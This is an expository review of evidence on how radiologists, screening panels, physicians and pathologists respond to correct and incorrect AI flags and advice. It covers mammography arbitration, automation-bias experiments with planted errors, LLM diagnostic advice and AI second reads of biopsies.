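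Xi and Golden (2026), two of the Google employees who worked on the system, conclude in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that research should focus on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Better explanations might have persuaded clinicians to accept some of the 24 accurate flags. More trust alone would have been a poor remedy, because clinicians would also have accepted false alarms, and the software was at fault for the 36 misplaced flags.

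### Do panels hold AI flags to a higher standard?

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD compared how a panel handled flags from an AI and flags from a colleague. Between April 2021 and June 2022 it enrolled 54,991 women and used the same three-reader arrangement as the German study, with an AI system made by Lunit. A flag from any reader led to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the cases by who had flagged them. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

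| Who flagged the case | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | PPV among recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

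The researchers suspected from the first two rows that the panel had recalled too few of the women flagged only by the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they wrote that radiologists seemed to rely differently on an AI's flag and on a fellow radiologist's, and that this could make AI look less useful than it is. If a panel recalls a woman whenever her chance of cancer seems high enough, whoever flagged her, cancer should be about equally common among the recalled women in each group. It was more than six times as common among the recalled women flagged only by the AI, as if the panel had required much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flag.

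Multiplying the recall rate by the PPV gives a fairer comparison. For AI-only flags, 4.6% recalled times a PPV of 22% is about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged. For flags from one radiologist, 14.2% times 3.4% is about 5. The AI's flags yielded about twice as many cancers per woman flagged, with a third of the recalls, so they evidently deserved at least as much attention as a single radiologist's. However, the comparison is based on only 19 and 9 cancers, and the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

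The PPV and the yield don't measure how many cancers the panel missed. The panel declined to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. The 19 cancers it found would be all the cancers in the group if none of these women had cancer, but only half if another 19 did. The PPV is 22% either way, because it is calculated only from the 86 women who were recalled.

A high PPV does not prove that the panel set a stricter standard for the AI's flags. Suppose the AI's lone flags are a mixture of a few fairly obvious cancers and a great many harmless shadows, while a radiologist's lone flags are mostly ambiguous. A panel applying the same standard to both would recall a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI, but find cancer in a larger share of those it recalled. Settling the matter would require the cancer rate in borderline cases, meaning the recalled women whose images looked least suspicious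 and the women sent home whose images looked most suspicious. Nobody has published that rate for ScreenTrustCAD.

The panel may instead have been too deferential to radiologists, an explanation that fits the figures equally well. When only one radiologist flagged a woman, the panel recalled 28 women without cancer for every cancer found. When only the AI flagged a woman, the panel recalled between three and four. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the cases, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

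### Comparing panels that recalled more and fewer women

If the Swedish panel was sending home many women with cancers that further tests could have confirmed, a panel that recalled more of the women flagged only by AI should have found more cancers. The German third-reader study by Lehnen and colleagues and the GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen allow a rough check of this.

| Programme | Flagged only by AI | Recalled | PPV among recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
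|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 861 | 17% | 6.7% | 12 |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |

The German panel recalled nearly four times as large a share as the Swedish one but found hardly any more cancers per flag. On this evidence, most of its additional recalls were false alarms, and a large amount of under-recall in Sweden looks less likely. But the three programmes used different products, and the German AI raised lone flags on a larger share of women. The German yield also rests on only ten cancers, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 21 per 1,000, and a doubling of the yield is hard to rule out.

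The German figures show the same imbalance between human and AI flags as the Swedish ones. By subtraction, the panel recalled 414 (40%) of the 1,041 women whom only radiologists had flagged, compared with 17% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet the two kinds of flag were equally likely to mean cancer. So in both countries, panels acted on human flags much more readily than their cancer yield justified.

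One possible reason is that the German conference consisted of two readers and a programme director. A radiologist who had raised a flag might well have been present to argue for it, but nobody was there to do so for the AI's flags.

### The case for subtler signs

Dembrower and colleagues suggested, as an explanation for their results, that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel could then see little reason to act, even if it did not mistrust the AI.

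Several reviews of old mammograms support this. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026) used two AI models to examine mammograms taken two and four years before a cancer diagnosis. Even when a model had marked the right place, radiologists judged that 83% to 89% of the mammograms were normal or showed only a minimal, non-specific sign. A Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, found that most interval cancers had subtle findings or none. Human readers would probably not have recalled these women, because doing so would risk many more false alarms.

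A third review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), looked at 46 interval cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography. Radiologists who knew the outcome classed eight of the cancers (17%) as clearly missed, 19 (41%) as true negatives and the rest as showing minimal signs. The AI had given its highest risk score to 17 of the 46 earlier examinations.

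This explains the behaviour of the AIMS panels rather well. They dropped 59% of the flags that human readers, working without software, had raised for interval and next-round cancers. An experiment by Sossavi and colleagues also fits this explanation. Second readers dismissed seven correct AI flags when they knew the first reader was an AI and six when they did not, although thirteen cases are far too few to rule out that knowing made a difference.

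But subtler signs only partly justify the panels' decisions. Arbitration now asks a human to look at the spot and confirm that something is there. If an AI's distinctive contribution is to respond to patterns too faint for humans to act on, this procedure will filter out that contribution, however open-minded the arbiters are. Recovering those cancers would mean treating the flag itself as evidence, even when the image looks unremarkable, and accepting more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on the AI. At the operating points used in AIMS, there would have been about 25 unnecessary recalls per cancer, and for many of those cancers the AI had marked the wrong place anyway.

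Some of the cancers that AI flags and radiologists miss are serious. AuntMinnie shows two that neither Swedish radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled the patients only because of the AI. One of the cancers, in a 55-year-old woman, was a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

Follow-up would show how many women like her the panel sent home. Dembrower and colleagues planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed, but the analysis does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, described interval-cancer results as still awaited in every trial. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the first, from the Swedish MASAI trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.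 But in MASAI, the AI determined how many radiologists read each case and also supported them as they read. The trial's interval-cancer results therefore reflect the whole screening process and cannot show what happened to women whom only the AI flagged and a panel dismissed.

Longer follow-up can only change the assessment of an AI flag from wrong to right. Van Winkel and colleagues pointed out, in remarks quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), that an AI recall that researchers first count as a false positive may later turn out to be right.

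### Trusting the AI only when it agrees

There is less evidence outside breast screening about what happens to individual warnings, but radiologists have described their attitudes to AI output. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists at an American practice that reads scans remotely. All had access to an AI tool that marks possible bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. About half (33, or 50.8%) said they trusted the output when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their initial impression.

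Taken at face value, that result means the AI can make radiologists more confident but cannot correct their mistakes, because they believe it only when it agrees with them.

The 3.1% may understate radiologists' willingness to act on a correct alert. The question also covered cases where the AI missed a bleed, and a radiologist who can see blood on a scan should not defer to an AI that has cleared it. Radiologists can also distrust an alert without ignoring it. Twenty of the 65 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 23 said that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Del Gaizo and colleagues collected opinions without matching them to scans, so their survey cannot show how many correct alerts these radiologists dismissed.

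Their wariness seems to have come largely from experience. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 complained about them in written comments, often blaming harmless calcium deposits or artefacts in the image. A third agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Among the 23 specialists in brain imaging, 12 agreed, and none trusted the AI when its result conflicted with theirs. As in the AIMS panels, people who have correctly dismissed many false alarms will find it hard to recognise a correct one.

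Twenty-one of the radiologists also said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. Seven said the output sometimes arrived late or was missing when they needed it. If a conflicting alert appears after the radiologist has signed the report, the decision has already gone out to the treating doctors, and acting on the alert means reopening the case.

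## When do clinicians give way to an AI that is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians often abandon correct answers when an AI disagrees. In mammography, they seem especially likely to do so when the AI has marked nothing. Yet only two of the 65 radiologists in the American survey said they trusted an AI that conflicted with their first impression.

### Two errors, measured separately

A clinician who gives way to a wrong AI may accept a false alarm and recall a healthy patient they would have cleared if reading alone. Or they may drop their own correct finding because the AI did not flag it.

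To measure either error, researchers need the same reader's answers with and without the wrong suggestion. A fall in sensitivity on cancers the AI missed shows that the reader dropped findings, and a fall in specificity on healthy people it flagged shows that the reader accepted false alarms. Averages over all cases can hide both errors because the AI's correct suggestions help readers on other cases. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI, then read them three more times with sham AI results that included eight false alarms and four misses.

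Giving way to a wrong AI can look rare when it is counted as a share of all decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each. After answering, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But the physician had been right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions, and physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of those (35%).

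According to the published counts, the other six reversals happened on questions where CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer. People change some answers whenever they can review them, so a fair test also needs readers who answer twice without AI.

### The July 2026 mammography experiment

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises a University of Nottingham experiment that measured both errors in experienced readers. *Radiology* published the experiment in July 2026. The researchers recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with Lunit's AI software, which outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

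The researchers used errors the AI had actually made, but they chose cases that contained many of them. The AI had missed 14 cancers, wrongly flagged 14 healthy women, correctly flagged 26 cancers and correctly cleared six women. Pathology or three years of follow-up determined who had cancer.

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the AI.

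Despite the false prompts, median specificity on the 14 healthy women rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader cleared three of them alone and five or six with the AI. Perhaps a low AI score reassures readers even when the AI has also drawn a box. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI drew three boxes, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI.

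Readers may also have become generally more reluctant to recall in the second round. Recalls fell in both groups of cases, and nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, which would have tested for this. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because recalls fell by almost half on the missed cancers and by only about a quarter on the false prompts.

Eye tracking showed that readers searched the images slightly less when the AI was wrong. On cancers the AI missed, their eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On false prompts, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images, the researchers said in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Pesapane's commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, treats the eye-tracking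 results as the explanation for the missed cancers. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may well have seen the lesion and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to prioritize avoiding missed lesions over avoiding extra prompts, because human readers may dismiss false prompts. They also say the number of prompts should not rise, since median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more prompts and 25 seconds with none. Lowering a given AI's operating point reduces missed lesions but adds prompts, so only a better algorithm can satisfy both recommendations.

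The advice also assumes that dismissing prompts does little harm. In the AIMS study, arbitrators who dismissed many false flags also dismissed most of the correct flags for interval and next-round cancers. A manufacturer that adds prompts to prevent one kind of error may therefore make the other more common.

### Harmful deference or sensible use of advice?

Readers whose sensitivity falls when they use AI may gain something in exchange, so the fall alone does not show that they used the AI badly. The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lets us compare the gains and losses. Six weeks after reading the cancer-enriched sample without AI, its three radiologists read the same 758 examinations again with Lunit's software. The researchers had set the software's operating point to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.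 The table gives the results before the consensus discussion.

| | Examinations flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 34% | 64% | 96% | 241 | 17 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 59% | 84% | 67% | 318 | 126 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% | 295 | 57 |
| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 96% | 261 | 15 |

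With AI, the radiologists flagged 23 fewer cancers and 69 fewer healthy women. The share of examinations they classified correctly rose from 75% to 81%. Their sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's.

The Swedish researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, a reader's operating point may drift towards the AI's, so that they miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. In the second, a reader may rely so heavily on the AI that they copy its mistakes and make more errors of every sort. The researchers argue that drift could be useful because it would make different readers' recall decisions more alike.

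Drift fits their figures well. The radiologists mostly gave up findings they had doubted from the start. They rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and with AI they changed their read on 30% to 48% of the examinations they had earlier rated 3, but on very few of those rated 4 or 5. False alarms fell by 55%, while the number of cancers flagged fell by only 7%. The radiologists had at first flagged a third of the healthy women, far more than any screening service could recall, so much of this change was sensible use of advice.

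Some women would still have been worse off with AI. After the consensus discussion, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 134 to 119 for tumours up to 15 mm, but only from 134 to 128 for larger ones. The radiologists also read faster with AI, taking 13 seconds per examination instead of 21, though having seen the images before could explain some of the difference.

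These losses may not carry over to ordinary screening. The original radiologists had flagged fewer cancers than the AI at the same specificity, so agreeing with it more often might have helped them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that seeing an AI's output led ten radiology residents to raise their level of suspicion more often than lower it, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The study judged their answers against expert opinion rather than biopsy results.

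Whether deference is harmful therefore depends on the thresholds at which the reader and the AI flag a case, and on how a service weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. The Swedish radiologists avoided three false alarms for every cancer they stopped flagging. A service might accept that trade-off if cancer is rare among its patients but reject it if most of them have it.

### Wrong advice from a language model

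Wrong advice from a language model comes as a fluent written argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of such advice on doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received its unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

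Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

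Those averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points per case for the reasoning score and 37 for the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

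However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. Some of the gap therefore reflects the benefit of right advice, and the trial cannot show how many of its physicians would have reached the correct diagnosis alone.

The same limitation applies to a randomised simulation at Ankara University. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either consistent with expert opinion or deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases with a consistent estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased AI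 recommendations made clinicians less accurate.

The CORA study included a baseline without AI and used the model's own errors rather than planted ones. With the AI, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 51% of their wrong answers and changed 4.4% of their right answers to wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates, their selectivity, was nearly 12, and a ratio of about 2.4 would have left accuracy unchanged.

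The physicians also missed more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They gave up 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have had a higher final score if they had always copied it.

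The physicians' resistance depended heavily on whether CORA's sources seemed to them to support its answer. They kept their own correct answer over CORA's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. Part of that difference may be because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues had asked the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but could not check that they did.

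### Who gives way most

Less experienced readers are usually more easily swayed. The best-known early demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two later imaging studies also compared readers by experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, and the AI gave a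 false alarm on half of them.

| Study | What the figures show | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | Correct ratings with right, then wrong, suggestions | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Milan) | Wrong suggestions followed when shown before the reader decided | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Harmless scans rated unremarkable without, then with, a false alarm | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
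| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right next step with consistent, then wrong, risk estimates | 77.3%, then 45.3% | 90.7%, then 89.3% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* is the source of the figures in the first row. The groups were small, with two radiologists at each level in Milan, three in the aneurysm study and ten in Ankara.

The results are mixed on whether experience fully protects clinicians from an AI's errors. The most experienced aneurysm readers accepted no more false alarms than before, and the advanced residents in Ankara barely changed their decisions. But the sensitivity of the Nottingham readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, fell by 32 points on cancers the AI had missed.

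Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. An experienced reader can inspect a false alarm and reject it, but if the AI marks nothing, the reader has no suggestion to inspect. The Ankara residents read written descriptions that already contained the findings, so a wrong estimate could change how they interpreted a lesion but could not stop them noticing it. Experience may protect clinicians from wrong AI advice better when they are judging a visible finding than when they are searching for one.

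The junior residents in Ankara made both kinds of error. When the AI rated a malignant case low-risk, their share of correct next steps fell from 92% to 48%. When it rated a benign case high-risk, the share fell from 76% to 48%. Each percentage is based on only 25 answers, but the results give reason to doubt the assumption, made in the advice to manufacturers, that readers will dismiss false prompts. When the AI's estimate was wrong, the seniors' median trust in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

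Clinicians give up doubtful findings most easily, and they are often right to. The two Swedish radiologists who shared the first-reader role dropped 29 of their 100 flags for distorted breast tissue, and 23 of those 29 women did not have cancer. They dropped 8 of 100 flags for calcifications, but 5 of those 8 women had cancer. A clinician who gives way only on subtle signs may therefore make better changes than one who occasionally gives way on clear ones.

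There is little evidence on the effect of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts and found that time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

Other evidence suggests that clinicians give AI too little weight. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers who were given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of making a correct final decision when that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 227 radiologists found that they underweighted the AI's information when reading chest X-rays. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), who cite that experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found no clear relation between experience and agreement with AI in routine practice. Some radiologists in their study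 rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the danger?

Critics object that these experiments contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see. The Milan researchers acknowledge this about their own study, in which they altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. They say the results show that readers can be swayed but don't estimate how often this happens in screening.

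Cancers missed by AI were far more common in the Nottingham test set than they are in real screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, reports pooled false-negative proportions of 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the operating point. In the Nottingham test set, 23% of cases were cancers that the AI had missed, about 200 times the higher figure. False alarms are common in real use, with a pooled false-positive proportion of at least 10.8% in the review, so a test set with many false prompts is much less artificial than one with many missed cancers.

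The number of patients harmed depends on how often the AI errs and how often clinicians then give way. An experiment with many AI errors can estimate only the second. Suppose an AI misses cancer in 12 of every 10,000 women screened, and a single reader's sensitivity on those cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Nottingham. The reader would miss about four more cancers per 10,000 women, compared with about 90 that English screening normally finds. This estimate is probably too high, since the Nottingham readers recalled most of the healthy women too when reading alone. In ordinary screening they would have found fewer of these cancers in the first place, and a second reader might have caught some of those the first reader missed.

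In other cases, AI helps. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested radiologists with an AI working at its ordinary accuracy. Hall (2025) reports that with AI support, the 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms were 4% better at separating cancers from healthy cases, on a measure that covers all decision thresholds. They also spent more time looking at lesions, but neither their sensitivity nor their specificity changed significantly.

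One defense of these experiments is that clinicians may give way more often when errors are rare, because they have less reason to stay alert. The CORA study gives some reason to take the experimental rates seriously. Its model was wrong in only about one decision in eight, with no planted errors, yet physicians abandoned correct answers about as often (35%) as the Milan radiologists did when a wrong suggestion followed their own reading (34%). In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

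In routine practice at one American hospital system, radiologists accepted more of an AI's flags over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used records of 117,063 scans to study software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year after it arrived, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need an independent reading of the scans on which radiologists accepted the AI's flag.

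## How do disagreements play out in pathology?

When a pathologist and an AI disagree about a biopsy, the pathologist can often settle the matter before the report goes out, because the tissue is still in the laboratory. Staff can cut a deeper slice or apply another stain, and a colleague can look at the same slide, usually without the patient having to come back. The extra tests help most in deciding whether cancer is present and much less in grading it, where experts often disagree with one another.

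### How an AI second read works

Pathologists diagnose biopsies by examining thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which laboratories increasingly scan. In a second read, the AI checks the scanned slides after the pathologist has made a diagnosis. The US regulator FDA (2025) describes this process in its clearance of Galen Second Read, a product for prostate biopsies made by Ibex.

The software runs on cases that the pathologist has called benign. It checks that each image contains enough tissue in focus, then scores how likely the slide is to contain cancer. If the score is above a preset threshold, the software raises an alert with a heatmap of the suspicious area. The pathologist looks again and may change the diagnosis to cancer, seek more information before deciding, or reject the alert, which requires no further action.

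This design can catch a missed cancer but not a false diagnosis of cancer, because the software never contests a case that the pathologist has called malignant.

The British study Articulate Pro checked for both errors. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) tested Paige Prostate at three NHS hospitals. For 386 cases at two of them, pathologists locked a full draft report before they saw the AI's output. The protocol required a review if the draft and the AI disagreed about whether the case contained cancer or suspicious tissue, or about the highest grade of cancer. It ignored differences between the top two grades, which rarely affect treatment. The reporting pathologist then chose whether to order a stain or ask a colleague.

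### One alert from start to finish

Browning and colleagues describe one of these reviews in detail:

1. The pathologist noticed a tiny group of glands, thought it was probably benign and locked a draft report of no cancer.
2. The AI marked the same spot as suspicious. Accepting the flag would turn a benign case into a cancer case, so the protocol required a review.
3. The laboratory applied a stain for two proteins, p63 and AMACR. p63 marks a layer of cells that surrounds benign prostate glands and is missing in cancer, while AMACR is usually more abundant in cancer.
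4. The review concluded that the spot was cancer of Grade Group 1, the lowest of five grades, and the pathologist signed an amended report.
5. The patient's doctors offered him active surveillance, which means regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment, and he accepted. They would not have offered it after a benign report.

The pathologist had seen the spot and was considering a stain, but expected the AI to flag it and held off until it did. The case therefore counts as a cancer that the AI caught and the pathologist missed, even though the pathologist might have ordered the stain without the AI. Second reads also carry a risk, because if a pathologist relies on the AI to flag a doubtful spot and the AI doesn't, nobody may order the test.

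### How many alerts change a diagnosis

Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel was one of the first providers to use an AI second read routinely. In results published in 2020, its system had read 941 prostate cases and raised 560 cancer alerts. Pathologists ordered deeper cuts or extra stains after 51 of those alerts, and the paper describes one missed cancer.

Maccabi then added a second read for breast biopsies. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) followed its use for 16 months. *Validation and three years of clinical experience* (Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues, 2024) covers three years in which CorePlus, a laboratory in Puerto Rico, used a successor to Maccabi's prostate software. Ibex made the software for both laboratories. It employed some of the breast study's authors, and two of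 the Puerto Rican study's authors own shares in it.

| Study | Cases read by AI | Alerts or reviews | Reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbank and colleagues, breast | 5,954 | 590 alerts | "Several"; no total published |
| Santa-Rosario and colleagues, prostate | 9,267 | 2,113 alerts | 160 |
| Browning and colleagues, prostate | 386 | 158 reviews | 21 |

The British figure includes 16 reviews that pathologists chose to carry out although the protocol did not require them. The Puerto Rican total combines 1,733 cancer alerts, which led to 136 changed diagnoses, with 380 alerts about grade, which led to 24. (The paper's text gives 128 instead of 136, but its yearly figures add up to 136.)

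The Puerto Rican software flagged 5.7% of the slides from benign cases but 39.5% of those cases, because a benign case had about 13 slides on average and one flagged slide was enough to raise an alert. Any AI that checks many slides per patient will have this problem unless its false-alarm rate per slide is very low.

About one in 13 of the cancer alerts changed the diagnosis. That is a far higher yield than in the Aberdeen mammography evaluation, where fewer than 1% of the cases flagged only by the AI turned out to be cancer, probably mainly because men who have a prostate biopsy already have some sign of disease. About half of the Puerto Rican cases contained cancer or suspicious tissue, so a flagged case was much more likely to be cancer to begin with.

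Nobody knows how many of the other 1,597 cancer alerts were correct. The pathologist whose diagnosis was in question usually reviewed the alert alone and decided whether to change the diagnosis. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) reports that studies for the US clearance of Ibex's prostate software found missed cancers in 13% of consecutive patients whom pathologists had first diagnosed as benign. At that rate, the Puerto Rican laboratory would have missed about 570 cancers, but it revised only 136 cases. The real number could be much lower because the patients and laboratories were different. An independent review of a sample of rejected alerts would have given a better estimate.

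The share of cancer alerts that changed a diagnosis also fell, from 8.5% and 8.9% in the first two years to 6.0% in the third. The pathologists may have learned from earlier alerts and missed fewer cancers, or they may have become quicker to reject alerts. The drop is small enough that chance could also explain much of it.

### Settling the matter with more evidence

Pathologists can resolve most alerts without another test. In the Maccabi breast study, they resolved 75% by looking again, and could usually name the harmless feature that had triggered the alert, such as dead fatty tissue or benign overgrowth. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, a Dutch trial in lymph nodes, similarly reports that the AI's false alerts were mainly blood vessels, immune cells and nerves, which pathologists recognised easily. Arbitrators of mammograms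 often see only a faint shadow, so they can rarely be as sure why the AI was wrong.

The other 25% of the breast alerts led pathologists to order more sections or stains, and 2% of those went to a third opinion. In one case, a pathologist had diagnosed a benign breast condition, but after an alert, deeper sections and a p63 stain showed atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer.

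In another case, a pathologist had diagnosed a 30-year-old woman with high-grade cancer confined to the milk ducts and suspected that a tiny part had spread beyond them. The AI flagged invasive cancer, the pathologist found several invasive areas, and stains confirmed them. Those areas tested positive for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target, so the amended report affected the choice of treatment.

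Radiologists rarely have such an option. To find out whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer, they usually have to recall the woman and may have to take a biopsy. A false alarm in pathology mostly uses laboratory money and staff time, so pathologists can justify following up weaker alerts.

Settling disagreements still takes time. The third hospital in Articulate Pro completed only 11 cases with locked drafts and compulsory reviews, because the data entry and reviews took too long. Some laboratories avoid the delay by ordering stains before anyone has disagreed. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, note that some stain every prostate case, despite the expense. In a survey for the lymph-node trial, 12 of 16 Dutch laboratories stained breast cancer patients' nodes before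 viewing the ordinary slides.

AI can also reduce the number of stains. In the last phase of Articulate Pro, when pathologists could consult the AI at any point while reading, they requested stains in a smaller share of cases than before the AI arrived. The share fell from 39% to 24% in one hospital, from 26% to 14% in the second and from 40% to 21% in the third. Browning and colleagues attribute this to greater certainty.

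Using fewer stains saves money, but a stain provides evidence that does not depend on the AI. If pathologists skip it because the AI's output has reassured them, they lose a chance to discover that they and the AI were both wrong. The study could not measure how often that happened, because its reference standard was the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the AI's output.

### When there is no single right grade

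Prostate cancers are graded from 1 to 5 by how abnormal their glands look, and the grade helps doctors choose between monitoring and treatment. Extra stains can help show that cancer is present, but grading still depends on a pathologist's judgement of the glands' pattern.

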